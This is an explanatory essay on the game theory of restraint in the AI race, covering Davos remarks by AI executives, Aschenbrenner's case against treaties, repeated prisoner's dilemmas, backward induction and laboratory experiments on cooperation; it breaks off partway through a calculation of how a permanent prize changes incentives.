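# Why cooperation on AI restraint may unravel as self-improving AI comes within reach

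## Restraint between rivals and the shadow of the future

Restraint in AI development means that a developer or a state advances the technology more slowly than it could, or halts the work. The issue arises among the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and between governments, above all those of the United States and China. No authority can force all these rivals to slow down, so an agreement between them has to rest on each side's own interest in keeping it.

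Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers an account of how such an agreement can hold. Rivals who expect to deal with each other again can hold each other to a bargain, because a side that cheats now loses the other's cooperation later. Theorists call the influence of future dealings on present decisions the shadow of the future. AI development may put unusual strain on this mechanism. If one more advance could give one side a lead that its rival can never undo, the rival could not punish that side afterward for cheating to get it. Rivals who see such a moment coming may have less reason to cooperate beforehand.

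### What two chief executives said at Davos

The heads of some leading developers say they would welcome a slower pace. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building larger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. Robert Wright, who quoted the exchange in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, liked the answer but called it an easy thing to say, since nobody expects the other players to agree any time soon.

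Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the subject on a panel with Hassabis. Amodei thought AI might outdo humans at everything within a year or two, while Hassabis put it five to ten years away. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said he preferred the longer timeline and asked why the industry could not slow down to it. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides hold back. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

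The economists Fudenberg and Koh open their theoretical paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), with these remarks and infer that every developer would like a slower pace if its competitors slowed down too. Their account combines two separate occasions. They present "I would prefer that" as Amodei's response to the question about a pause, but those words came at the end of the joint panel, after the moderator expressed hope that the technology would take a little longer. It is also unclear who said them. The article the economists cite, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, credits Amodei, while the Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) credit Hassabis. The inference still holds because both men said on the same stage, in different words, that they would like more time and that getting it would take coordination.

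Such statements are easy to make, though Hassabis has since proposed a body that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes. Developers can sincerely want everyone to hold back and still all keep racing, because each may have good reason to go as fast as it can while its rivals are not holding back.

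### Why self-improving AI might decide the race

When asked what to watch over the coming year, Amodei named AI systems that build AI systems, and Hassabis agreed. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Amodei described a loop in which a developer uses models that are good at coding and AI research to produce the next generation sooner. That generation is better at the same work, so the one after it comes sooner still. He said that some parts of the loop are hard to speed up, including chip manufacturing and model training time. Hassabis was less sure that the loop would run without a human in it. He could see it working in coding and mathematics, where a developer can check an answer quickly, but had more doubt about fields that require running experiments or building hardware.

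The loop makes a lead in the race more valuable. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. At an ordinary pace, the leader is ahead by three months of progress, and the follower can hope to close the gap. If AI research speeds up tenfold, three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader speeds up first, so its lead in capability grows even if the follower stays three months behind. If that lead grows large enough, it becomes a permanent prize, an advantage the rival can never undo or match. The advance that might win this prize is the last step, because the loser may then have no ordinary means of punishing the winner.

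Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the political conclusion in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks it fanciful to hope for an international treaty on AI safety, and his reasons come down to four premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, gives its owner a decisive military and economic advantage.
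2. Once AI systems improve themselves, a lead of mere months may be enough to secure that advantage for good.
3. Governments that take AI seriously enough to want a safety treaty will also have understood the first two points.
4. A party to the treaty could win the necessary months with a secret crash program.

Each side therefore has a strong motive to break the treaty and good reason to fear that the other will break it first. Aschenbrenner calls any arms control arrangement in the early phase around superintelligence "extremely unstable" because he thinks "breakout" is too easy.

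He supports this with a comparison to nuclear weapons. The arms control of the 1980s cut the American and Soviet arsenals substantially but left each side with thousands of warheads. If one side had cheated by building a few hundred more, it would have gained no decisive advantage, because the other could still have destroyed it. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far more fragile, since the first country to rebuild a small arsenal could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble that world, and that fast technical change would make it even more fragile.

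The third premise is the most interesting of the four because the understanding that would bring governments to negotiate, which seems a reason for hope, would also tempt them to walk away. The argument depends most on the second premise, which Aschenbrenner's own figures support only in part. His model of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, against Iraqi losses in the tens of thousands. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speedup of somewhat more than ten times. At that rate a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage, but a lead of three months would amount to only a few years of progress in weapons. For a lead of months to be decisive, he needs something faster or stranger, such as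 a system that can shut down an opponent's forces by hacking before anyone has built new weapons. He treats this as plausible rather than established, and other writers doubt that such a lead would last.

His remedy is for the United States and its allies to get perhaps two years ahead of China and then offer it a deal from a position of strength. Others who see the same difficulty want to work on restraint directly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably use a good deal of restraint as it approached very powerful systems. He wants the world at least to build the ability to slow or stop AI development. He too counts distrust between states among the serious obstacles. Judging how serious it is requires understanding how distrustful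 rivals ever manage to cooperate.

### The dilemma in a single round

Two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will decide. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The payoffs measure whatever the rivals care about, such as revenue, security or the chance of avoiding an accident.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
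| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Racing while the other side holds back is defection, and the payoff of 5 is the temptation.

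Mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. A side that switched to restraint while the other kept racing would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could go from 3 to 5 by racing. Communication alone does not help. Even if A sincerely promised to hold back, B would still do better by racing.

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer wrote that the executives at Davos were admitting to being trapped in one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the research organization RAND, titled a report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round of the dilemma between the United States and China. In Root's model, cooperation would bring the highest economic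 growth, yet the two countries settle into sabotaging each other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects the description on the ground that a large enough danger to both sides changes the payoffs. The numbers in the table leave that danger out and describe a race in which each side would like to win alone, which makes restraint harder to achieve.

### What repetition changes

Companies and states deal with each other repeatedly. If A and B play the same round over and over, each can make its behavior depend on what the other did before. A round might be one generation of models or the six months between two inspections.

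A payoff that arrives later usually counts for less. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received in the next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a unit received next round is worth 0.9 now, and a unit received the round after that is worth 0.81. δ can fall below 1 because of impatience, as when a company that needs revenue this year cares less about next year, or because of doubt about whether there will be a next round. A perfectly patient player who sees a 90% chance of each further round should also use a δ of 0.9.

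The simplest way to enforce restraint is a strategy with the name grim trigger: hold back until the other side defects once, then race in every round from then on. Suppose that both sides follow it. A side that keeps to restraint gets 3 in each round, and the stream is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A side that defects gets 5 once. After that the other side races forever, the best reply to which is to race as well, so the defector gets 1 in every later round:

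5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as defection when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a defector gains immediately by getting 5 instead of 3. The denominator is how far its payoff falls once punishment begins, from 5 to 1. A larger temptation raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it.

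At a discount factor of 0.9, the condition holds easily, since restraint is worth 3/0.1 = 30 and defection is worth 5 + 0.9/0.1 = 14. The defector gains 2 today but loses 2 in every later round, and those losses have a present value of 18. At a discount factor of 0.4, defection is worth more, at about 5.7 compared with 5 for restraint.

A threat works only if the other side believes it. This one is believable because once A expects B to race forever, A can do no better than race too. No other strategy could keep both sides to restraint in every round at a lower discount factor, since a side can always guarantee itself 1 per round by racing, and grim trigger already pushes a defector down to that. The weakness of grim trigger is that one defection, or one mistake that looks like a defection, ends cooperation for good.

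The calculation also assumes that the victim notices defection at once. If a defector can race in secret, it collects 5 in each round until its rival finds out. With a discount factor of 0.9, six secret rounds are not enough to make defection worthwhile, since it is then worth about 28.7, against 30 for restraint. With seven, defection is worth about 30.9, and restraint fails. This is why so much of the debate about AI agreements concerns monitoring. Carlsmith points out that limits on research into better algorithms are much harder to check than limits on computing hardware, so states that distrust each other may keep racing in ways inspectors cannot detect.

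### What the folk theorem leaves open

The result for grim trigger is a special case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Suppose a game has no known end, and the players care enough about the future and can see what the others have done. Then any pattern of play can be self-enforcing if it gives each player, on average, more than that player could secure against the worst the others can do. In the example, each side can secure 1 per round, so any average above 1 for both sides can be sustained if some mix of the four boxes in the table produces it.

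That includes mutual restraint, but also far less attractive arrangements. Suppose that A and B both hold back in even rounds, while in odd rounds A races and B holds back. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B does much worse than under mutual restraint but better than in an open race, so sufficiently patient players could sustain even this lopsided bargain by threatening to race if either departs from it. Racing in every round also remains self-enforcing, because if A is certain that B will race forever, A has no reason to hold back, however patient it is.

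The theorem shows that selfish rivals can cooperate, which a single round of the dilemma seems to rule out. It does not guarantee that they will, or show how to get from a race that has already begun to mutual restraint. A discount factor of 0.9 permits restraint, but whether restraint comes about depends on what each side expects the other to do, which the theorem does not determine.

### A test with a four-sided die

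Pedro Dal Bó, an economist at Brown University, found the earlier laboratory evidence on how people play such games thin and contradictory. In some of the older studies, participants played against the experimenter instead of each other, or earned money that was not proportional to their points. Dal Bó (2004) tried to improve on these studies in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, in which 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played the prisoner's dilemma for cash through computer terminals. They earned an average of about $19 for roughly an hour. No two of them met in more than one match, so nobody could carry a grudge or a reputation from one match into another.

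An experiment cannot repeat a game forever, but it can leave the number of rounds to chance, with the probability of another round serving as the discount factor. After each round, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of the whole room to decide whether the match continued. The chance of another round was 3/4 in one version and 1/2 in another, and in a third each match lasted a single round.

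The participants cooperated in 9% of their decisions in the one-shot game, 27% when there was an even chance of another round, and 38% when the chance was 3/4. These figures leave out the first three matches of each version, when people were still learning.

On its own this could just mean that people cooperate more in longer games, so Dal Bó ran a second set of sessions in which everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. Matches with a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round last four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared them with matches of exactly four. In the first round, both groups had the same expected number of rounds ahead and differed only in whether they knew when the match would end. In that round, 46% cooperated when the end was random and 35% when it was known. The gap was wider by the fourth round, when 35% cooperated if the die might still extend the match and 11% did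 if everyone knew the match was ending, about as many as in the one-shot game. As players gained experience over ten matches, cooperation fell from about 32% to 21% in the four-round games but showed no such decline in the games with a 3/4 chance of continuing.

The experiment also tests the threshold formula directly. Dal Bó used two payoff tables, both of which paid 100 points for defecting alone and 10 for cooperating alone. The first paid each player 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, which puts the threshold at (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. The second paid 75 and 45, for a threshold of about 0.45. An even chance of another round falls between the two thresholds, so cooperation can be sustained only under the second table. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds under the second table and in 3% under the first. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation was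 slightly less common under the second table, so a more cooperative group of students does not explain the difference.

These results strongly support the theory's account of when cooperation becomes possible. They also confirm how little the folk theorem guarantees. Even with a 3/4 chance of another round, well above both thresholds, both players defected in almost half of all rounds and both cooperated in only a fifth to a quarter. The students, who were playing for a few dollars, also had advantages that AI developers lack. They knew the exact odds of another round, they learned immediately what the other player had done, and their payoffs never changed.

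The players also had the advantage that nothing they did could affect the die, so a defector was exactly as likely as a cooperator to face the same opponent again. Suppose instead that racing ahead in some round might win the permanent prize. The defector still collects its extra 2 at once, but the later loss, worth 18 in the example, shrinks or disappears because the rival may no longer be able to impose it. Restraint depends on the later loss outweighing the immediate gain, and in such a round it may no longer do so. Aschenbrenner's case against treaties amounts to a claim that AI development is approaching such a round.

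## Why a known last round undoes cooperation, and how far it does in experiments

If both sides can foresee a round in which neither will be able to punish the other, cooperation may also break down in earlier rounds. A side that expects its rival to race at the end has less to lose by racing a little earlier, and the rival can work this out too. Game theory predicts that when everyone knows the number of rounds, this reasoning makes cooperation fail from the very first one. Cooperation in experiments usually fails close to the end, and it begins to fail earlier only as players gain experience.

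### Working back from the end

Suppose A and B play exactly ten rounds, and both know it. The payoffs are the same as in the example (3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim). Later payoffs count in full to keep the sums simple, but a discount factor of 0.9 would not change any step of the argument.

Backward induction starts with the final move and works toward the first. After round 10, neither side can punish or reward the other, so round 10 is a single-round dilemma and both race. In round 9, each side knows the other will race in round 10 whatever it does now, so neither gains anything from restraint and both race again. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round, back to round 1. Each side ends up with a total of 10, whereas ten rounds of mutual restraint would have brought each of them 30.

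Theorists call this spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones unraveling. Longer games unravel too, since with 1,000 rounds the argument just takes 1,000 steps. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) uses the same payoff table and also gives racing in every round as the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each side's plan is a best reply to the other's from every point in the game, including points that those plans would never lead to.

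Threats that nobody would carry out do not help either. Suppose A and B settle on a pair of plans, however elaborate, that leads to restraint in at least one round. Say the last round in which either side holds back is round 6, and A holds back in it. From round 7 on, both race and get 1 each. If A also raced in round 6, it would gain 1 or 2 in that round, depending on what B does. It would lose nothing afterward, because it could keep racing, and a side that races always gets at least 1. A would do better to change its plan, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Every equilibrium therefore leads to racing in every round. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, this is true even if the players can coordinate their plans through shared random signals.

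### What the argument assumes

The round-by-round argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Both sides know which round is the last, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.
2. The single round has only one self-enforcing outcome, which is mutual racing.
3. Each side cares only about its own payoff.
4. Each side chooses rationally at every point and expects the other to do so at every later point, whatever has happened before. Each also expects the other to expect this, and so on.

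If any of these fails, restraint may survive. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small doubt about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible again. If a single round had both a good and a bad self-enforcing outcome, the players could reward earlier restraint by choosing the good one at the end. If A's dislike of cheating a faithful partner outweighed a gain of 2 points, A would not race in round 10 against a partner it expected to hold back.

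The argument requires a much stronger assumption than that both sides are rational. If they are rational, it follows only that they race in round 10. For A to race in round 9, it must also believe that B is rational, since otherwise B might reward restraint in round 10. To race in round 8, A must believe that B believes that A is rational. Each earlier round requires one more layer of belief, so cooperation in a ten-round game unravels back to round 1 only with nine layers, and the players must keep holding all these beliefs whatever happens during play.

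### The chain store and the surprising cooperator

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten published a chain-store story that has made many people doubt the induction. The chain has branches in several towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop, and the chain decides whether to respond with a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market would, so it makes sense only as a warning to competitors in later towns. As Trockel (1986) explains, the story is about whether a monopolist can rationally scare off competitors with threats.

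Backward induction predicts that every competitor will enter and the chain will never fight. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share the market, and the competitor there can safely enter whatever happened earlier. A price war in the next-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* presents the game as one in which well-informed players will not behave as the theory predicts, and connects it with the known difficulties of the prisoner's dilemma over a fixed number of rounds. Selten wrote that he would try deterrence if he had to play the chain. He had found that mathematically trained people accept the logic of the induction but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior" (quoted in Kaneko and Ishikawa 2023, *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*).

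Selten thought the explanation lay in the limits of human reasoning. Other critics found fault with the induction itself, which has to predict how B would respond if A held back in round 1, even though the theory says A would never do so. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) treats the question of what B should then expect as a critical point for the whole method. B might put A's move down to a slip and expect racing from round 2 on. B might also conclude that A does not reason as the theory assumes, and will perhaps go on holding back as long as B does. B may then do best to hold back for a while too. But if A can foresee this reply, holding back in round 1 could have been a sensible move from the start.

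Pettit and Sugden were among the philosophers and economists who raised this kind of objection in the late 1980s, in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989). Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, says these critics considered the assumptions behind backward induction quite implausible, if not incoherent.

### Aumann's reply

The mathematician Robert Aumann defended the induction with a theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proved that, given this knowledge, play in a game of perfect information follows the path that backward induction predicts. In such a game, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The repeated dilemma does not quite fit, because both sides move at the same time in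 each round.

His proof assumed that each player would act rationally even at points the player knows the game will never reach. Critics disputed this assumption, so he later gave a proof without it for one game, the centipede game. In this game, Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If she passes and Bob stops, she gets 1 and Bob gets 4. If both pass and Ann then stops, she gets 4 and Bob gets 3. The payoffs keep growing in this way, so both would gain by passing for a long time, but each always prefers stopping now to having the other stop next.

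Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, assumes only that players are rational at points that play actually reaches, and that they all know this at the start. Some turn must then be the last that play can reach. Suppose it is Ann's second turn, where she stops and leaves Bob with 3. One move earlier, Bob knew that play could go no further than that, and he could have stopped and taken 4. If he were rational, he would have done so, and play would never have reached Ann's second turn. The same argument rules out every other turn after Ann's first, so she stops on her first turn. The proof doesn't depend on what anyone would do after an unexpected move, because it reasons back from the supposed end of play. The earlier proof that no equilibrium contains restraint works in much the same way.

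Aumann considers the critics' objection unsound, but admits that the weaker assumption is not enough in every game. He also insists that knowledge here means absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability 1. This makes the theorem hard to refute but limits what it can predict. Players with such knowledge never see anyone cooperate unexpectedly. A developer that sees its rival hold back therefore learns that the players lacked this knowledge, and the theorem no longer applies to its decision.

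Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* comes closer to this situation. It shows that the induction needs players to know that everyone will be rational later in the game, but not that everyone was rational earlier. B can therefore treat A's restraint in round 1 as a mistake and still expect A to race from then on. This is consistent, but it becomes harder to believe if A makes the same mistake five times in a row, because people normally take past behavior as evidence about future behavior and the induction requires B to ignore that evidence.

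Theorists have not fully settled the matter. Binmore, who had questioned backward induction since 1987, replied to Aumann that rational players would not necessarily return to it after someone had departed from it. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), a later paper on the same side of the debate, accepts that reinterpreting "knowledge" can justify Aumann's claim. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists seemingly contradictory results: some theorists derive backward induction from common knowledge of rationality, some find the standard models incomplete, and some find the assumption itself problematic or inconsistent. Much of the disagreement is about what it means to imagine a rational player at a point that a rational player would never have reached.

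Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed a more practical approach that is also one of the oldest. A player assigns a probability to each later choice in the game, then picks the best move given those probabilities. The player still works backward from the end, but uses a guess about how the rival will behave instead of assuming the rival is certain to be rational. This avoids the paradox and is much closer to what advisers to a company or government could actually do.

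### Gains too small to chase

Roy Radner, another economist, kept the known last round but relaxed the assumption that players take every available gain. Suppose that A and B both use grim trigger for ten rounds, and so get 30 each. The best that A can do on its own is to race in round 10, for a total of 27 + 5 = 32, a gain of 2. In a game of 100 rounds the gain is still 2, on a total of 300. In Radner's near-equilibria, or ε-equilibria, players are content to come within some small amount ε of the best they could get. If neither side will race for a gain of 2, restraint holds in all ten rounds, although both know when the game ends.

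Cooperation unravels through a series of small temptations. A cut-off strategy cooperates conditionally until a chosen round and defects from then on. Suppose both sides plan to race from round 8. A can gain 2 points by racing from round 7 instead, while B loses 3. If B then also moves its cut-off to round 7, each side is 2 points worse off than before A's change. Over ten such steps, each side's total falls from 30 points to 10. Because each step offers only a small gain, players who ignored such gains would never start the process.

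Speed of reaction matters too, because a defector gains only until its partner responds. Friedman and Oprea tested this in 2012 by comparing prisoner's dilemma games of eight separate rounds with games in continuous time, where players could change their move at any moment. Cooperation was much higher in continuous time. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel review this and other experiments in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) and see the result as support for Radner's idea.

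Two more accounts predict that cooperation will last until near the end. Kaneko and Ishikawa study a centipede game of 100 moves, in which the player with the final move gets 203 for stopping and 202 for going on. They assume that people with limited abilities cannot always rank two payoffs, and keep doing what they have been doing until something gives them a reason to change. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, such players go on to the last move or the one before it, while very able players stop at once. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* looks instead at the minimal payoffs players could end up with. The minimal payoff from cooperating is higher in longer games, but it falls as a game goes on and eventually drops below the minimal payoff from defecting.

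### How much trust cooperation needs

The experiments make more sense with a measure of how risky it is to cooperate. Suppose that A considers only two plans for the ten rounds, grim trigger and racing throughout, and thinks that B has chosen one of the same two. If both use grim trigger, A gets 30. If A uses it and B races throughout, A gets 0 once and then 1 nine times, for a total of 9. If A races throughout, it gets 14 against grim trigger and 10 against racing. Let p be the probability that B uses grim trigger. The two plans are equally good for A when

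30p + 9(1 − p) = 14p + 10(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/17, or about 6%. Above that, grim trigger is the better of the two. A risks losing a single point in the first round and stands to gain 16 if B turns out to be cooperative. In a game of four rounds p would have to be 20%, and in a game of two rounds A would have to be certain.

Embrey and colleagues use the general form of this calculation. Take the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the unit. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, and H the number of rounds. The trust that cooperation needs is then

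p = ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ − g).

In the example, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. More rounds lower the necessary trust because they add to the reward of cooperation, while a player who stops after being cheated once can lose only one round's worth. The formula ignores that a player could do better by defecting in the last round, so it measures how attractive cooperation looks at the start and does not describe an equilibrium. It also suggests that the paradox about the surprising cooperator has some practical importance. After A has held back in round 1, nine rounds remain, and B needs only about a 7% chance that A will keep cooperating to prefer grim trigger to racing.

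### Thirty matches with a known end

Earlier experiments seemed to disagree about whether people learn to defect sooner. In 1986, Selten and Stoecker had people play 25 matches of ten rounds each. Embrey and colleagues report that players cooperated first and then defected to the end in about 18% of the first five matches and 96% of the last five. The average round in which players intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. This looks like backward induction, although Selten and Stoecker inferred many of these intentions from written comments, and the group of players included in the average changed from match to match. In 1993, Andreoni and Miller found the reverse, with the average first defection moving later over 20 ten-round matches, from round 1.5 to round 5.5.

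Embrey and colleagues gathered the raw data of five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, with 340 participants in total. They then ran their own experiment with 212 students at New York University. In every version, mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points per round and mutual defection 39. With the hard payoffs, a lone defector got 87 points and the cooperating partner 5, while with the easy payoffs they got 63 and 22. A match lasted four or eight rounds, and everyone knew which. Each student played only one of the four combinations of payoffs and match length, for 20 or 30 matches, with a new randomly chosen partner each time.

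| Version | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

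The key comparison was between the two middle versions, an eight-round game and a four-round game that need equal trust. Many researchers had supposed that people cooperate more in longer games because it is hard to think backward through many rounds. If so, the eight-round game should produce more cooperation. The paper states that the two versions match exactly in the trust they need, and the payoffs confirm this, since both give 17/41. (The text puts g at 2.5 for the hard game, which would make the figure 0.39, but g is 3 in the payoffs that the students saw.) First-round cooperation was statistically indistinguishable in the two versions, which counts against the idea that longer games simply confuse people. However, cooperation was still 12 points higher in the longer game in later matches, and with 50 to 60 students in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

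Backward induction faces its hardest test in the long, easy game, where first-round cooperation rose from 57% in the first match to 88% in the thirtieth, the opposite of what the induction predicts. Meanwhile, cooperation declined from the last round backward. It almost disappeared in the last round, rose briefly before falling in the next-to-last round, and rose for longer before falling in the round before that.

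Embrey and colleagues explain both movements by what players learn. At first, many players switch between cooperation and defection. With practice they settle on cut-off (or "threshold") strategies. In the long, easy game, such a strategy could account for 57% of play in the first match and 89% in the last, and the same shift appeared in every earlier experiment where the researchers could measure it. A player who learns to cooperate steadily until round 5 stops defecting by accident in round 2, so the average first defection comes later even if the player never becomes more cooperative. This is why Andreoni and Miller's players seemed to move away from backward induction.

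Once players use cut-offs, each has an incentive to defect just before their partner does. If a partner will defect from round 7, the best reply is to defect from round 6. Among pairs that cooperated in the first round of the long, easy game, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience. Leaving aside breakdowns in round 1, the most common round for cooperation to collapse became about one round earlier for every ten matches. At that pace, thirty matches were far too few for the collapse to reach round 1.

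To see what would happen with more practice, the researchers fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 matches. In the long, easy game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80% even after many simulated matches, though it was still slowly falling. In the other three versions, overall cooperation soon dropped below 10%. When the simulated students from the long, easy game were given the hard payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches. This suggests that cooperation had unraveled slowly because of the payoffs, not because those students were unusually patient. In the easy game, the better strategies all earned nearly the same, so a player who defected a round too late lost little and had little reason to change, much as Radner's theory would suggest. These results depend on the learning model, and the researchers do not rule out that cooperation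 would eventually settle at some positive level.

Mistaken expectations may also slow the breakdown of cooperation. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked players what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally accurate, but in games with a known end, players were somewhat too optimistic about their partners' cooperation in the late rounds. People who overestimate how long cooperation will last have less reason to defect early.

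### Who still cooperates at the end

A player who cooperates for six rounds and defects in the last may have been acting strategically all along, or may be willing to reciprocate but have grown more pessimistic about the partner as the end approached. Reuben and Suetens (2012) and Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) designed experiments to separate these two motives. Embrey and colleagues report that both teams found people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons. This is a problem for any agreement that must hold through its last round, because people who cooperate strategically stop when there are no future rounds to gain from.

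It is not the only motive, however. In 2017, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues ran by far the longest of these experiments, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches online over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection in a match initially came earlier as the days passed, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even though this cost them significant money. They kept cooperation going among the other players, who always had a fair chance of being matched with one of them.

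In a large population, a cooperative minority can sustain cooperation for weeks, but two developers or two states in a race could not count on this in the same way. In pairs drawn at random from Mao's group, both players would be steady cooperators only about 16% of the time.

### A race without rehearsals

Developers and governments will approach the last step of the AI race at most once, so they will not have thirty matches to learn how others behave near the end. The closest comparison is therefore how people played their first match. In the five versions with eight or ten rounds whose players had no experience with another version, between 36% and 61% cooperated in the first round of that match, and between 14% and 26% in the last. Beginners defected less at the end than experienced players did, but they were also much less willing to cooperate at the start. Students learned both the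 near-90% cooperation in the long, easy game and the defection that followed it.

Lack of practice may slow unraveling, but it also leaves each side with little evidence that the other will cooperate at all, so it does not clearly favor restraint.

Rivals can make up for some of the missing practice by reasoning. A government can hire game theorists, and Aschenbrenner's warning about treaties is already this kind of advice. The closest experimental evidence comes from Kagel and McGee, who in 2016 compared individuals with teams of two that could talk before choosing. According to Embrey and colleagues, teams defected earlier and their cooperation unraveled faster, though some cooperation persisted. In the recorded conversations, teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to do so one round sooner, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing.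 Discussion led them through a step or two of backward induction, but not all the way back to the first round.

Even Selten's mathematically trained acquaintances, who understood the induction, would not act on it. Advisers would probably still make a known last round more dangerous than it is among students, mostly in the rounds just before it, where one or two steps of reasoning are enough to see the reason to defect.

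The stakes were small. In the easy game, defecting on a cooperative partner earned an extra 12 points, worth about four cents in most sessions, so a student who cooperated a round too long lost very little. Radner's players also hold back because the gain from defecting first is too small to matter to them, and a permanent prize would remove that reason.

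## How a permanent prize changes the incentive to hold back

In the ten-round game and in the laboratory, the last round arrived on schedule whatever the players did, but the last step in AI development happens only if someone takes it. If both sides can stop short of it, they may never reach the round in which cooperation breaks down.

### Ends set by a date and ends brought about by an advance

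Some arrangements end on a fixed date, while others end only when one party acts. A lease runs out on a certain day whatever the landlord and tenant do, so each can reason backward from that day. But two countries may share a river for centuries, until the one upstream builds a dam that lets it cut off the water. If it never builds the dam, the arrangement has no last round from which to begin backward induction.

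In AI development, the last step toward the permanent prize is a developer's own advance, because someone has to build the system that might win it. But that step may get easier even while every developer holds back, because chipmakers sell faster processors to all kinds of customers and researchers publish better algorithms.

### What the prize does to the sums

In the running example, each side still gets 3 a round if both hold back and 1 if both race, a lone defector gets 5 while its rival gets 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Now suppose that a lone defector also has a chance q of turning its lead into a permanent prize. If it succeeds, it gets 10 in every later round and its rival gets 0. If it fails, the rival punishes it by racing, as before, and both get 1 a round from then on.

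One unit in every later round is worth 9 today, so defection is worth

5 + 9 × (10q + 1 − q) = 14 + 81q.

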